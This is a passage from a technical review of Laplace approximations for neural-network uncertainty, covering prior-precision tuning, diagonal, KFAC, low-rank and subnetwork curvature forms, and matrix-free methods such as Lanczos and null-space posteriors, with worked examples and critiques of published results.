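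The probability of 0.78 alone is not enough to tell how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. A logit of 1.25 with no variance gives the same probability, and in that case all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Separating out the epistemic part requires keeping the variance.

For more than two classes, Daxberger and colleagues list three options. The simplest is to draw score vectors from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each and average the results. This takes little compute because the network doesn't have to run again. The Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over whole sets of class probabilities, so it retains some information about how uncertain the probabilities are. The third option, their software's default, is an extended probit approximation, which shrinks each class's score according to that score's variance before applying the softmax.

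The extended probit approximation ignores covariances between classes, so its probabilities can be wrong. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 0, each with a variance of 4. If the scores always rise and fall together, their difference is certain and the correct probability of the first class is 0.88. If they are independent, the difference has a variance of 8 and the probability is about 0.73. The extended approximation gives 0.78 in both cases. It can also change the predicted label if the highest score is much more uncertain than the next highest.

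### Choosing the prior precision

In flat directions, λ alone sets the variance, so the choice of λ also affects the class probabilities. If the logit of 2 gets its variance of 4 entirely from these directions, quadrupling λ raises the probability from 0.78 to 0.84 and dividing λ by four lowers it to 0.68, with no change in the training data.

One way to choose λ is to maximize the evidence, or marginal likelihood. With the trained weights held fixed, the part of its logarithm that depends on λ is

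−(λ/2)‖ŵ‖² + ½ Σᵢ log(λ / (λ + hᵢ))

where hᵢ is the curvature from the data along the i-th eigenvector of the curvature matrix. The maximum satisfies λ‖ŵ‖² = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ). The sum on the right is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. For example, if it comes to 50,000 and the squared weights add up to 5,000, then λ = 10. Flat directions add nothing to the sum, so their variance of 0.1 is really an extrapolation from the other directions. It is only right if one prior suits them all.

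Maximizing the evidence relies on the Gaussian being a good approximation, and it doesn't fix the problem with sampling. In the two-weight network it raises λ from 0.1 to 0.45, but the sampled outputs then average 0 instead of the target of 1. Immer and colleagues object to any adjustment of λ after training, because ŵ is then no longer the MAP estimate for the prior in use. Daxberger and colleagues describe updating λ during training instead, which keeps the weights and the prior consistent.

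Another way is to choose the λ that gives the highest likelihood on held-out validation data. This assumes that the validation data resemble the data the network will be used on. They usually also resemble the training data, so they may be little help in judging how uncertain the network should be elsewhere. Sampling adds a further problem, because the highest likelihood will come from a λ large enough to keep the samples close to ŵ. Roy and colleagues had to use a large λ to get meaningful samples on CIFAR-10, and they note that this shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

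Some researchers add out-of-distribution data to the tuning set and choose λ so that the network is uncertain on that data. This addresses the flat directions more directly, but only for the kinds of unfamiliar input in the tuning set. A λ chosen on photographs of house numbers might not suit a scan from a new machine. Tuning this way also makes later test results on similar data look better than they should.

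The linearized network's predictions still depend on λ. In the MNIST experiment by Bergamin and colleagues, tuning λ by the evidence raised the linearized network's accuracy only slightly, from 94.0% to 94.9%, but cut its calibration error from 16.9% to 6.3%. On a small dataset of vehicle silhouettes, tuning raised accuracy from 44.9% to 73.9%, still below the 79.5% of the trained network alone, and increased the calibration error from 9.0% to 26.6%. The linearized network has the same mean scores as the trained network whether or not λ is tuned, so its lower accuracy probably comes from averaging only 30 samples of very uncertain scores.

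The best λ for calibration may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the MNIST experiment, tuning λ improved the linearized network's calibration but slightly reduced its AUROC on all three sets of unfamiliar images, for instance from 0.876 to 0.854 on pictures of clothing.

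## Which simplified forms of the curvature matrix are affordable, and what do they lose?

Several simplified forms of the GGN fit in ordinary memory, even for a network with tens of millions of weights. The diagonal form keeps one number per weight, KFAC keeps two small matrices per layer, and a low-rank form keeps only the directions of highest curvature. Subnetwork and last-layer forms keep an exact matrix for some weights and hold the others fixed. KFAC usually gives better predictions than the diagonal form, and applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer often works better than applying it to every weight.

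The table gives the memory each form needs for a standard U-Net with 31 million weights and two classes. The last column compares the variance of a linearized prediction under each form with the variance under the full GGN for the same λ.

| Form | Memory | Error in the predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Full GGN | 3.8 petabytes | None |
| Diagonal | 124 megabytes | Too large or too small |
| KFAC | About 1.2 gigabytes | Too large or too small |
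| Low-rank, 100 eigenvectors | 12 gigabytes | Never too small |
| Subnetwork of 10,000 weights | 400 megabytes | Never too large |
| Last layer, 130 weights | 68 kilobytes | Never too large |

### The diagonal

The diagonal form sets every off-diagonal entry of the curvature matrix to zero, so inverting it takes one division per weight. For a network with one output, each diagonal entry is a sum of squared derivatives over the training examples, weighted by the curvature of the loss. The derivatives must be squared before they are added, because derivatives from different examples can cancel. Segmentation networks have hundreds of thousands of outputs per image, so even the diagonal takes too long to compute, and segmentation researchers have used a further approximation called diagonal backpropagation.

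Suppose two weights have a precision matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1.8 off it. The data contribute 1.8 to every entry, because both weights always affect the output equally, and the prior adds λ = 0.2 to the diagonal. The inverse has 2.63 on the diagonal and −2.37 off it, so each weight has a variance of 2.63. The diagonal form ignores the off-diagonal entries and gives each weight a variance of ½ = 0.5.

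For combinations of the weights, the diagonal form can overestimate or underestimate the variance. The difference between the two weights has a variance of 10 and their sum has a variance of 0.53, but the diagonal form gives 1 for both. The data only contain information about the sum, so a familiar input, whose output depends on the sum, should get a much smaller variance than an unfamiliar one whose output depends on the difference. The diagonal form gives both inputs the same variance.

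Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, recall the reason for the 0.5. The reciprocal of a diagonal precision entry is the variance a weight would have if all the other weights were known, which is never more than its actual variance.

Keeping only the diagonal can greatly overstate the variance in some directions even when the off-diagonal entries are small, because small entries can add up. Their small size is one argument for the diagonal form, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) cites evidence that the diagonal entries within a block of the Fisher are roughly five times as large as the off-diagonal ones. But if 1,000 weights each have a precision of 1 and every off-diagonal entry is 0.2, the precision in the direction that moves them all equally is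 1 + 999 × 0.2 ≈ 201, so the diagonal form overstates the variance in that direction by a factor of about 200. This is an extreme case, since real entries differ in size and sign.

### KFAC

KFAC, originally developed to speed up training, keeps interactions between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. In *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (2018), Ritter, Botev and Barber used it for a Laplace approximation and found that it gave better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data than the diagonal form.

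The two matrices come from the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector a by its weights W to give s = Wa. The weight in row i and column j affects the network only through sᵢ, and its effect on sᵢ is proportional to aⱼ. So the derivative of a network output with respect to that weight is the output's derivative with respect to sᵢ, times aⱼ. Let b hold the derivatives with respect to s, with a column for each network output. The layer's part of the Jacobian, transposed, is then a ⊗ b. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. Substituting this into JᵀAJ gives one example's contribution to the layer's block of the GGN:

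(aaᵀ) ⊗ (bAbᵀ)

The exact block is the sum of these terms over all N training examples. KFAC replaces that sum with a single product:

U ⊗ V, with U = (1/N) Σ aₙaₙᵀ and V = Σ bₙAₙbₙᵀ

This is only an approximation, because a sum of Kronecker products is not usually a Kronecker product. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and there are two training examples. The first example activates only the first input, and its loss depends only on the first output. The second does the same with the second input and output. The exact curvature might then be 1 for the two weights that join each input to its matching output, and 0 for the other two weights. The 4 × 4 curvature matrix would have a top-left block with diagonal (1, 0) and a bottom-right block with diagonal (0, 1). These blocks are not multiples of the same matrix, as they would have to be in a Kronecker product.

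In this example, KFAC gives all four weights a curvature of 0.5, so with λ = 0.01 each gets a variance of 1.96. The variance should be 0.99 for the two weights that the data constrain and 100 for the other two. KFAC can therefore also hide which weights the data constrain.

The replacement is exact if the entries of aaᵀ are uncorrelated with those of bAbᵀ across the training examples. This holds in a deep linear network with squared error, because b and A are the same for every example. It generally doesn't hold in a ReLU network, because the input also determines which units are active, and therefore the derivatives.

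For large layers, the saving in memory is enormous. A 3 × 3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels has 9 × 512 × 512 ≈ 2.36 million weights. Its full block has 5.6 trillion entries and takes up 22 terabytes. U is a 4,608 × 4,608 matrix and V is 512 × 512, so together they take up 86 megabytes. (That is still nine times as much as the weights themselves.)

U ⊗ V is also easy to invert with the prior included. Each of its eigenvalues is an eigenvalue of U times an eigenvalue of V, so software can diagonalize the two small matrices and add λ to every product. This includes the prior exactly, unlike the shortcut of adding √λ to each factor.

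Dropping the interactions between layers can also make the variance too small. In the two-weight network with output ab and λ = 0.1, each layer has a single weight, so KFAC is the same as the diagonal form. It gives a variance of 1 instead of 10 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. This brings the average of the sampled outputs from −3.8 back to 0.9, because the lost covariance between a and b had pulled it down. The improvement doesn't carry over to large networks. Immer and colleagues used KFAC when they sampled their CIFAR-10 classifier, and its accuracy still fell to about 22%.

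### Weights shared across an image

A convolution uses the same weights at every position in an image. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, treat it as a linear layer that acts on the patch around each position. The derivative with respect to the weights is then a sum over positions, Σₘ aₘ ⊗ bₘ, so even one image no longer gives a single Kronecker product. They describe two ways to restore the single product.

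KFAC-expand treats each position as a separate training example, which drops the products of derivative contributions from different positions. If two positions each contribute 1 to the derivative of the same output, the true curvature is (1 + 1)² = 4, but KFAC-expand gives 1² + 1² = 2. If they contribute 1 and −1, the true curvature is 0, but KFAC-expand still gives 2.

KFAC-reduce saves time and memory by averaging the inputs over all positions, summing the derivatives over all positions, and then multiplying the two results. It is inaccurate when inputs and derivatives vary together across the image. For example, if two positions have inputs of 1 and −1 and derivatives of 1 and −1, the products sum to 2, but KFAC-reduce gives 0 because the average input is 0.

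KFAC-expand is designed for losses with a term for every position, as in segmentation, and KFAC-reduce for losses with one term per image. Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that each is exact for deep linear networks in its own setting. However, the proof for KFAC-expand covers only networks that process each position separately, so it doesn't apply to a U-Net, whose 3 × 3 convolutions mix neighbouring positions.

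In the only test that bears on Laplace approximations, Eschenhagen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 classification and tuned its weight decay during training by maximizing the evidence, using each version of KFAC in turn. KFAC-reduce took half as long as KFAC-expand, but its negative log-likelihood was worse, at 0.70 against 0.42. With data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, the figures were 0.35 and 0.24, although KFAC-reduce was then slightly more accurate. KFAC-reduce is the version that is exact in linear networks when each image has one loss term, as in classification. Exactness in linear networks therefore looks like a poor guide to which version will work better.

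KFAC is also easy to implement wrongly. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues wrote the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) partly because existing packages are often undocumented and hard to test. One of their warnings is about scaling. In the deep learning framework PyTorch, the averaged cross-entropy divides by the number of labels, not the number of images. For 512 × 512 segmentation, this makes the curvature too small by a factor of 262,144 times the number of images averaged. Unless the code multiplies the curvature by that factor, the prior outweighs the data.

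### Low-rank forms

A low-rank form keeps only the k largest eigenvalues of the GGN's data term and their eigenvectors. The Lanczos algorithm can find them using only matrix-vector products, though Raha and colleagues warn that such iterations can be numerically fragile for very large matrices. Each eigenvector has one entry per weight, so storing 100 of them takes 100 times as much memory as storing the network's weights.

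The variance in the discarded directions depends on which matrix is truncated. Truncating the precision sets the discarded curvature to zero and then adds λ in every direction, so the discarded directions have the prior variance, 1/λ. Truncating the covariance inverts the matrix only within the kept directions, so the discarded ones have zero variance. The table shows the variances for three directions when λ = 1 and only the steepest is kept.

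| Curvature from the data | Full matrix | Truncated precision | Truncated covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Truncating the precision overstates the variance in a discarded direction with curvature h by a factor of (h + λ)/λ, which is 4 in the middle row. The error is small if the discarded curvature is well below λ. Truncating the covariance is much worse because it keeps only the steepest directions, which have the smallest variances.

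Of the diagonal, KFAC, low-rank and subnetwork forms, only the subnetwork form gives discarded directions zero posterior variance. The diagonal form gave the difference of two weights a variance of 1 instead of 10, which is too small but not zero. KFAC has no directions of zero variance as long as λ is positive, and a low-rank precision gives discarded directions too much variance. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) nevertheless attributes to all four the flaw of "assigning exactly zero posterior variance to the discarded directions". That description also fits an inverse truncated after a few Lanczos steps, which is the problem the paper's own method corrects.

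Too little variance outside a small subspace seems to cause trouble in practice. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* describes an earlier scheme in which Izmailov and colleagues inferred a posterior in at most ten dimensions. The posterior was so concentrated that they had to flatten it artificially to get reasonable uncertainties.

### Subnetworks and the last layer

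A subnetwork Laplace approximation selects k weights, inverts their k × k part of the precision matrix exactly, and fixes all the other weights at their trained values. For k = 10,000, that part has 100 million entries.

Raha and colleagues prove that, for a linearized network, a Laplace approximation over a subnetwork never gives more predictive variance than the full Laplace approximation, on average over inputs like the training data. They also prove that adding weights to the subnetwork never reduces the variance. Both results in fact hold for every input, because fixing some of the weights amounts to assuming that their values are known, and learning part of a Gaussian vector never increases the variance of a weighted sum of its entries.

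The size of the shortfall depends on the input. In the example with 2 and 1.8, a subnetwork containing just one of the two weights gives a variance of 0.5 for both the sum and the difference. That is 95% of the correct value for the sum, which the data constrain well, but only 5% for the difference. A subnetwork can therefore miss nearly all the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs even when its estimates are accurate on familiar ones.

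The choice of weights also matters, and two published rules make nearly opposite choices. An earlier method by Daxberger and others picks the weights with the smallest diagonal curvature, because these have the largest estimated variances. Gradient-Laplace, one of two rules that Raha and colleagues propose, picks the weights with the largest average squared gradients of the output. In regression, if every weight has the same prior and the squared gradients are averaged over the training set, these are the weights with the largest diagonal curvature.

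Each rule can be justified. A weight attached to a pixel that is always black has a large variance but doesn't affect predictions on familiar images, so including it wastes space in the subnetwork. But the same weight could be a major source of uncertainty on an unfamiliar image where that pixel is bright. Raha and colleagues judge subnetworks by the average variance they recover on inputs like the training data, which favours their rule. Their other rule, Greedy-Laplace, starts with twice as many weights as needed and uses the off-diagonal entries to choose among them. They report strong results for both of their rules in regression and in a sequential decision problem, but those results don't show which weights are best for detecting unfamiliar images.

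Last-layer Laplace is a subnetwork approximation that covers only the final layer. A classifier with 512 final features and 10 classes has 5,130 weights in that layer, including biases, and their full matrix takes up 105 megabytes. The last layer of a two-class U-Net has only 130 weights, so its matrix is tiny. The approximation leaves out all uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar object the same features as a familiar one, both get the same uncertainty.

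Computation and memory requirements rank similarly in other models. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* compares full, block-diagonal, diagonal and last-component forms for models that multiply many small components together. To leading order, the three simplified forms need no more computation than the original training, and the last-component form uses the least memory when the data have many dimensions.

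### Comparisons between the forms

Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations of these choices on small image-classification benchmarks. More expressive covariances generally did better. They found KFAC a good compromise between quality and speed, and advised against diagonal forms because these performed "significantly worse than KFAC". When they applied the method to an already trained network, a last-layer approximation typically worked better than one over all the weights because it underfitted less. Their software therefore defaults to KFAC on the last layer.

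The results for a small network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, show where the three forms differ. The AUROC measures how well each form distinguishes clothing from handwritten characters, and all three forms covered every weight.

| Curvature form | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 89.4% | 0.302 | 0.832 | 29.5 s |
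| KFAC | 89.9% | 0.282 | 0.836 | 30.6 s |
| Full GGN | 89.8% | 0.285 | 0.876 | 62.8 s |

KFAC matched the full matrix on familiar images and took half as long to make predictions. But it was hardly better than the diagonal at detecting unfamiliar images, and the full matrix was clearly better than both. This fits the small examples above, in which neither the diagonal nor KFAC clearly separated measured from unmeasured directions. The comparison is imperfect because the curvature was also used to tune the prior during training, which probably produced somewhat different networks for the three forms.

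According to Grünefeld and colleagues, Daxberger and colleagues found that the variants needing the least computation, "diagonal and last-layer", often match or exceed more faithful ones. The results in Daxberger and colleagues' paper support this for the last-layer variant, but they report the opposite for the diagonal one.

The summary is part of an argument for dropping curvature altogether and giving every weight the same variance. The uncertainty of a prediction is then proportional to its squared gradient. Grünefeld and colleagues compared this equal-variance method with slow but accurate sampling on small synthetic problems. In classification, using the curvature gave almost no improvement. In nonlinear regression, it raised the rank correlation with the sampling results from 0.81 to 0.97, so the shape of the covariance mattered there.

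They also tested the last layer of a text classifier, which has 15,380 weights. Equal variances ranked the test inputs almost exactly as the full matrix did, with a rank correlation of 0.979. But the full matrix was an empirical Fisher that pooled several sets of 200 examples, and its rank can't exceed the number of examples. Many of the 15,380 directions therefore probably kept the prior variance, which is the same in every direction, so the close agreement is less surprising.

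*Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection (2023)* reports that replacing the curvature matrix with the identity matrix improved the detection of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and kept calibration adequate. In the FashionMNIST experiment, by contrast, the full matrix detected unfamiliar images best. The networks, datasets and methods all differ, so both results could hold. A good AUROC is weak evidence that a particular form of the matrix approximates the posterior well, because a good AUROC is evidently possible without any curvature information.

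## Can the full curvature be used without storing it?

Software can multiply the full GGN by a vector in one pass over the training data, without forming the matrix. Several methods use only these products to draw samples from the linearized posterior, or to find the directions of highest curvature or weight changes that leave the training predictions unchanged. Another method avoids the curvature matrix and gets the variance from a second, slightly altered training run. All these methods save memory, but most take more time, and some also change the posterior.

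### Multiplying by the GGN

For each training example, multiplying JᵀAJ by a vector v takes three steps. First, a forward pass computes u = Jv, the rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along v, by computing the rate of change of every intermediate value along with the value itself. The second step multiplies u by A. For softmax with cross-entropy, this turns u_c into p_c(u_c − ū), where ū is the average of u under the predicted probabilities, so A doesn't have to be stored as a matrix either. Finally, an ordinary backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. In the two-weight network with a = b = 1.1 and v = (1, 0), the forward pass gives 1.1, A is 1, and the backward pass gives (1.21, 1.21), which is the first column of the GGN.

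Each of the two Jacobian products scales like a forward pass in both time and memory (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022, *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*). Even an image with 524,288 outputs needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* checked the products' accuracy against an explicit GGN for a network of 2,701 weights, and the entries differed by only about 10⁻⁸.

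Multiplying a vector by the Laplace covariance is harder than multiplying it by the GGN, because the covariance is the inverse of the GGN plus λ. Iterative solvers can do it through repeated products with the uninverted matrix, but the number of products grows roughly with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) warn in *Bayes without Underfitting* that the GGN's condition number easily exceeds a million. A single solve could then take on the order of a thousand passes over the data, more than many training runs.

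Computation therefore still limits how much of a network people include in the approximation. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* perturbed an image-generating U-Net, but restricted its approximation to the first layer's weights because of the computation required.

### Sampling by fitting noise

Antorán and colleagues draw samples from the linearized posterior by solving an optimization problem for each one. They draw a weight change z₀ from the prior, with variance 1/λ for every weight, and a noise vector ε for the training outputs, with covariance A⁻¹. They then look for the z that minimizes

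½ (Jz − ε)ᵀ A (Jz − ε) + (λ/2)‖z − z₀‖²

where J and A cover the whole training set. At the exact minimum, ŵ + z is an exact sample from N(ŵ, Σ). Take one weight with λ = 1, J = 1 and A = 99. The minimum is at z = (z₀ + 99ε)/100, and since z₀ has variance 1 and ε has variance 1/99, z has variance 0.01. This is the inverse of 99 + 1, as it should be. In a direction that the data leave flat, z stays at z₀ and keeps the prior variance.

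Fitting the noise using small batches of data gives erratic gradients. Antorán and colleagues therefore replace ε with zero and z₀ with z₀ + (1/λ)JᵀAε, which they compute once. This removes the noise from the data term without changing the minimum. They show that the gradients become less erratic at the start of the optimization, and at the end if λ is large enough relative to the curvature.

The main source of bias is stopping before the minimum. With plain gradient descent from z₀ and small steps, stopping early always leaves too much variance, because the samples start with the prior's spread and the data gradually reduce it.

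The samples can also be used to choose λ. Maximizing the evidence requires the sum of hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ) over all directions. A sample's variance in direction i is 1/(hᵢ + λ), so the average of zᵀ(GGN)z over samples gives this sum without computing the eigenvalues. Antorán and colleagues alternate between drawing samples and updating λ. They found that this fails in networks with normalization layers, which rescale intermediate values, because the evidence is then ill-defined. They therefore give each weight a prior precision proportional to its diagonal entry in the GGN. This prior differs from the one corresponding to the ordinary weight decay used in training.

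Once the samples exist, predictions take little computation. For each sample z, one forward pass computes J(x)z for every output at once, whereas the exact covariance needs a backward pass for each output. With 64 samples, each variance has a standard error of about 18%, which may be accurate enough for a map of uncertain pixels. But each sample is as large as the network, so storing 64 for a standard U-Net takes 7.9 gigabytes.

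Antorán and colleagues applied the method to a U-Net with 2 million weights that reconstructs an image of 251,000 pixels from tomographic measurements. This is a regression task, but its number of outputs is comparable to that of segmentation. They used an equivalent form of the problem whose size depends on the number of observations instead of the number of weights. Their largest network was ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet.

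### The Lanczos iteration

The Lanczos iteration approximates the directions of highest curvature. It starts with a random vector and multiplies it by the GGN. It removes the parts of the result that point along the two most recent vectors, rescales what is left to length one, and repeats with this new vector. In exact arithmetic, every new vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so it needs only three vectors in memory at a time. The coefficients from k steps form a small k × k matrix whose largest eigenvalues approximate those of the GGN.

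Rounding errors spoil this, because once the iteration has found an eigenvector accurately, later vectors regain a component along it and the iteration finds it again. The usual remedy is to subtract from each new vector its components along all earlier ones, which requires keeping them all in memory. Recovering the eigenvectors requires the full set anyway, and for a standard U-Net, a few hundred vectors exceed the memory of most graphics cards.

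To restore the variance that a truncated inverse discards, Fifen and colleagues estimate the average variance of the unexplored directions and assign it to each of them. They estimate it with stochastic Lanczos quadrature, running short Lanczos iterations from random vectors after removing the explored directions from each vector. They also keep the interaction between the explored and unexplored directions, which takes only a few extra vectors. Running 50 initial Lanczos steps, then 10 steps from each of 100 random vectors, would take about 1,050 matrix-vector products.

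In the earlier example with curvatures of 99, 3 and 0, truncating the covariance left the last two directions with no variance. This method gives both a variance of 0.625, the average of the correct values. If at least 95% of directions are flat, that average lies between 0.95/λ and 1/λ. Truncating the precision instead of the covariance is then simpler and nearly as accurate, since it gives 1/λ with no extra products.

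Fifen and colleagues tested their method on a clothing classifier with 11,878 weights, few enough that they could also compute the full Laplace approximation. They found almost no difference between the two. Their largest network had about 673,000 weights.

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* instead leaves the variance outside the Lanczos directions at zero, so it samples only within an "active subspace" of the steepest directions. It adds directions until 90% intervals cover at least 90% of held-out observations. It also averages the loss over the training examples instead of summing it, which makes the posterior much wider. On a one-dimensional regression problem with 50 training points, two directions were enough with the averaged loss, against 31 with the usual sum. With 1,000 points, two were still enough with the averaged loss, while the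 sum required 43 and the predictions became visibly worse. On a concrete-strength dataset with a network of about a million weights, three directions were enough with the averaged loss. With the sum, the 90% intervals covered only about 60% of the observations even with 50 directions.

These results are only weak evidence for the averaged loss, because the intervals include uncertainty about the weights but not the noise in the observations. With enough data, the width of a correct interval for the weights' effect shrinks towards zero, so the interval should miss most noisy observations. Requiring it to cover 90% of them makes epistemic uncertainty stand in for aleatoric uncertainty. Averaging the loss also stops precision from growing with the data. For the coin, the precision would be 0.16 after either 10 or 100 tosses. The intervals may be useful in practice, but they no longer measure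 how much uncertainty more data would remove.

### Weight changes that leave the training predictions alone

Miani and colleagues propose a different posterior that depends only on which directions are flat. It is a Gaussian centred on ŵ with covariance (1/λ)(I − P), where P projects onto the directions in which the data contribute any curvature. Flat directions keep the prior variance, and all others get zero variance. In the example with curvatures of 99, 3 and 0, the variances are 0, 0 and 1.

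The flat directions form the null space of the GGN. Moving the weights within this space doesn't change the linearized network's predictions on the training data, so this posterior can't underfit there. Miani and colleagues prove that its covariance differs from the Laplace covariance by at most 1/(τ + λ) in any direction, where τ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the GGN. The bound is tight if τ is large compared with λ. But the GGN of a deep network typically has many eigenvalues close to zero, and if τ is far below λ, the bound is about 1/λ, which is the prior variance and therefore uninformative.

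This posterior treats every training output as noise-free. In the coin example, the only weight has some curvature after any number of tosses, so its variance would be zero after ten tosses or a hundred. Miani and colleagues intend the method for data with little noise, such as clearly labelled photographs, and say its use on noisier data remains unresolved. The method would be hard to apply to tumour outlines on which experts disagree.

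#### Alternating projections

To draw a sample, the method takes a random vector from the prior and removes the part that would change the training predictions. Doing this in one step requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training output. With 50,000 images and 10 classes, that matrix would take up a terabyte.

The alternative is to work in batches. A weight change keeps all the training predictions unchanged only if it keeps those of every batch unchanged. So the algorithm projects the vector onto the null space of each batch in turn, then repeats the cycle. With 16 images per batch, each step only requires inverting a 160 × 160 matrix. Each projection partly undoes the earlier ones, but this effect shrinks with every cycle.

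The error shrinks more slowly when the batches are similar. If two batches each constrain one direction, and those directions are 60° apart, each cycle multiplies the error by cos² 60° = 0.25, so five cycles reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. At 10° apart, the same reduction takes about 226 cycles. Near-duplicate images in different batches could therefore slow the method down a lot. Stopping early leaves some variance in directions that should have none.

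In a network with far more weights than training outputs, the memory requirement is similar to that of training, and each sample takes about as long as one training epoch per cycle. The evidence also gives the best λ directly, as the number of constrained directions divided by ‖ŵ‖². (The formula in the paper is the reciprocal of this, which is the prior variance.)

The batch inverses become very large in segmentation. A single 512 × 512 image with two classes needs a matrix with 524,288 rows, which takes up 1.1 terabytes. Miani and colleagues have a second version for networks with many outputs, which keeps each example's loss, rather than each output, unchanged to first order. Each image then adds one constraint instead of half a million, but this allows much larger changes to the predictions. The network could become worse at one pixel and better at another, as long as the image's total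 loss stayed the same. An image that the network fits perfectly has a loss gradient of zero, so it adds no constraint.

#### Results

Miani and colleagues compared both versions with last-layer and diagonal Laplace approximations on small image classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For the trained network alone, the score is the highest class probability, and for the other methods it is the largest variance among the class scores.

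| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Trained network | Null space | Null space, loss version | Last layer | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / clothing | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.793 | 0.772 |
| Clothing / digits | 0.714 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.768 | 0.726 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.863 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.917 |

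The null-space posterior was at least as good as the trained network in all four cases, but only the clothing classifier improved much. The theory doesn't imply a large improvement, because it guarantees zero variance only for the training images, and a new image of a familiar kind will usually have some variance.

On familiar test images, the null-space posterior had the same accuracy and likelihood as the trained network. The loss version did much worse, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.225 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.080 for the trained network, and 2.643 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.422.

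Miani and colleagues nevertheless report that the loss version improved calibration on the digits, with an expected calibration error of 0.666, compared with 0.787 for the trained network. These figures can't be expected calibration errors in the usual sense. The trained network was 97.7% accurate with an average confidence of 98.1%, so its error could be at most 0.042. The loss version was 94.9% accurate with an average confidence of 81.3%, so its error was at least 0.136. By the usual definition, the loss version made calibration on the digits worse.

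A larger test used a network with 4 million weights, trained on photographs of faces, to detect kinds of face left out of the training set. For bald people, the AUROC was 0.81 for the null-space posterior and 0.80 for a linearized Laplace approximation built from Lanczos vectors, compared with 0.71 for a deep ensemble and 0.54 for a diagonal Laplace approximation. The results for people with glasses and with moustaches were similar, though the ensemble did nearly as well as the best methods on glasses. Ignoring the *size* of the curvature in the constrained directions therefore seems to affect detection little, while ignoring correlations between weights makes it much worse.

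The largest test applied the loss version of the method to a vision transformer with 28 million weights, trained on ImageNet. The network's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6%, and its negative log-likelihood rose from 1.358 to 1.427. Calibration error improved from 0.136 to 0.107, and the AUROC for pictures of places barely changed, from 0.751 to 0.756. The method can run at this scale, but the benefit was small.

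### Compressing the Lanczos vectors

Sketched Lanczos (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) estimates the variance under the null-space posterior without storing the Lanczos vectors in full. With λ = 1, the variance of an output is the squared length of its gradient minus the squared length of the gradient's component in the constrained directions. The calculation therefore depends only on lengths and angles, which a random compression can approximately preserve.

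The compression, called a sketch, flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, applies a Fourier transform to spread the information evenly, and keeps a random subset of the results. The method compresses each Lanczos vector as soon as the iteration produces it and discards the original. At the end, it makes the compressed vectors perpendicular to one another, which removes the duplicates that rounding errors caused. If each vector shrinks to 100,000 numbers, 100 vectors for a standard U-Net take 40 megabytes instead of 12 gigabytes. To make a prediction, the method compresses the new input's gradients in the same way.

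The compression adds a random error on top of the bias from using only k directions. Keeping this error within a fixed bound requires a sketch size roughly proportional to k times the number of outputs. With 100 directions and 524,288 outputs, the sketch would be larger than the U-Net's 31 million weights, so the guarantee doesn't help with a whole segmentation map. It could still apply to a few pixels or to a summary of the image.

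The experiments used networks with 15,000 to 200 million weights and limited every method to the memory needed for three uncompressed vectors. On a clothing classifier with 40,000 weights, this method's AUROC for detecting digits was 0.94, against 0.80 for a low-rank Laplace approximation and 0.92 for a deep ensemble. On a digit classifier with 15,000 weights, its AUROC for detecting clothing was only 0.26, much worse than guessing, while the diagonal approximation and the ensemble both reached 0.94. On the 200-million-weight transformer, its AUROC for eight image classes left out of training ranged from 0.37 to 0.83.

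These comparisons depend heavily on the memory limit, which let the low-rank approximation keep only about three directions. In the test on faces, where methods could store 300 vectors, sketched and ordinary Lanczos scored almost the same. Sketching therefore helps mainly when memory is very limited.

### A second training run

*Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning* (McInerney and Kallus, 2024) also avoids curvature products. The method continues training from ŵ with the loss L(w) − δf(x, w), where the small number δ sets the reward for raising the output at the input of interest, x. The output moves more when the data determine it poorly.

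Dividing the change in the output by δ gives the Laplace variance. Near ŵ, the gradient of L is H(w − ŵ), and at the new minimum it must equal δJ(x)ᵀ. The weights therefore move by δH⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, and the output changes by δJ(x)H⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, which is δ times the linearized variance.

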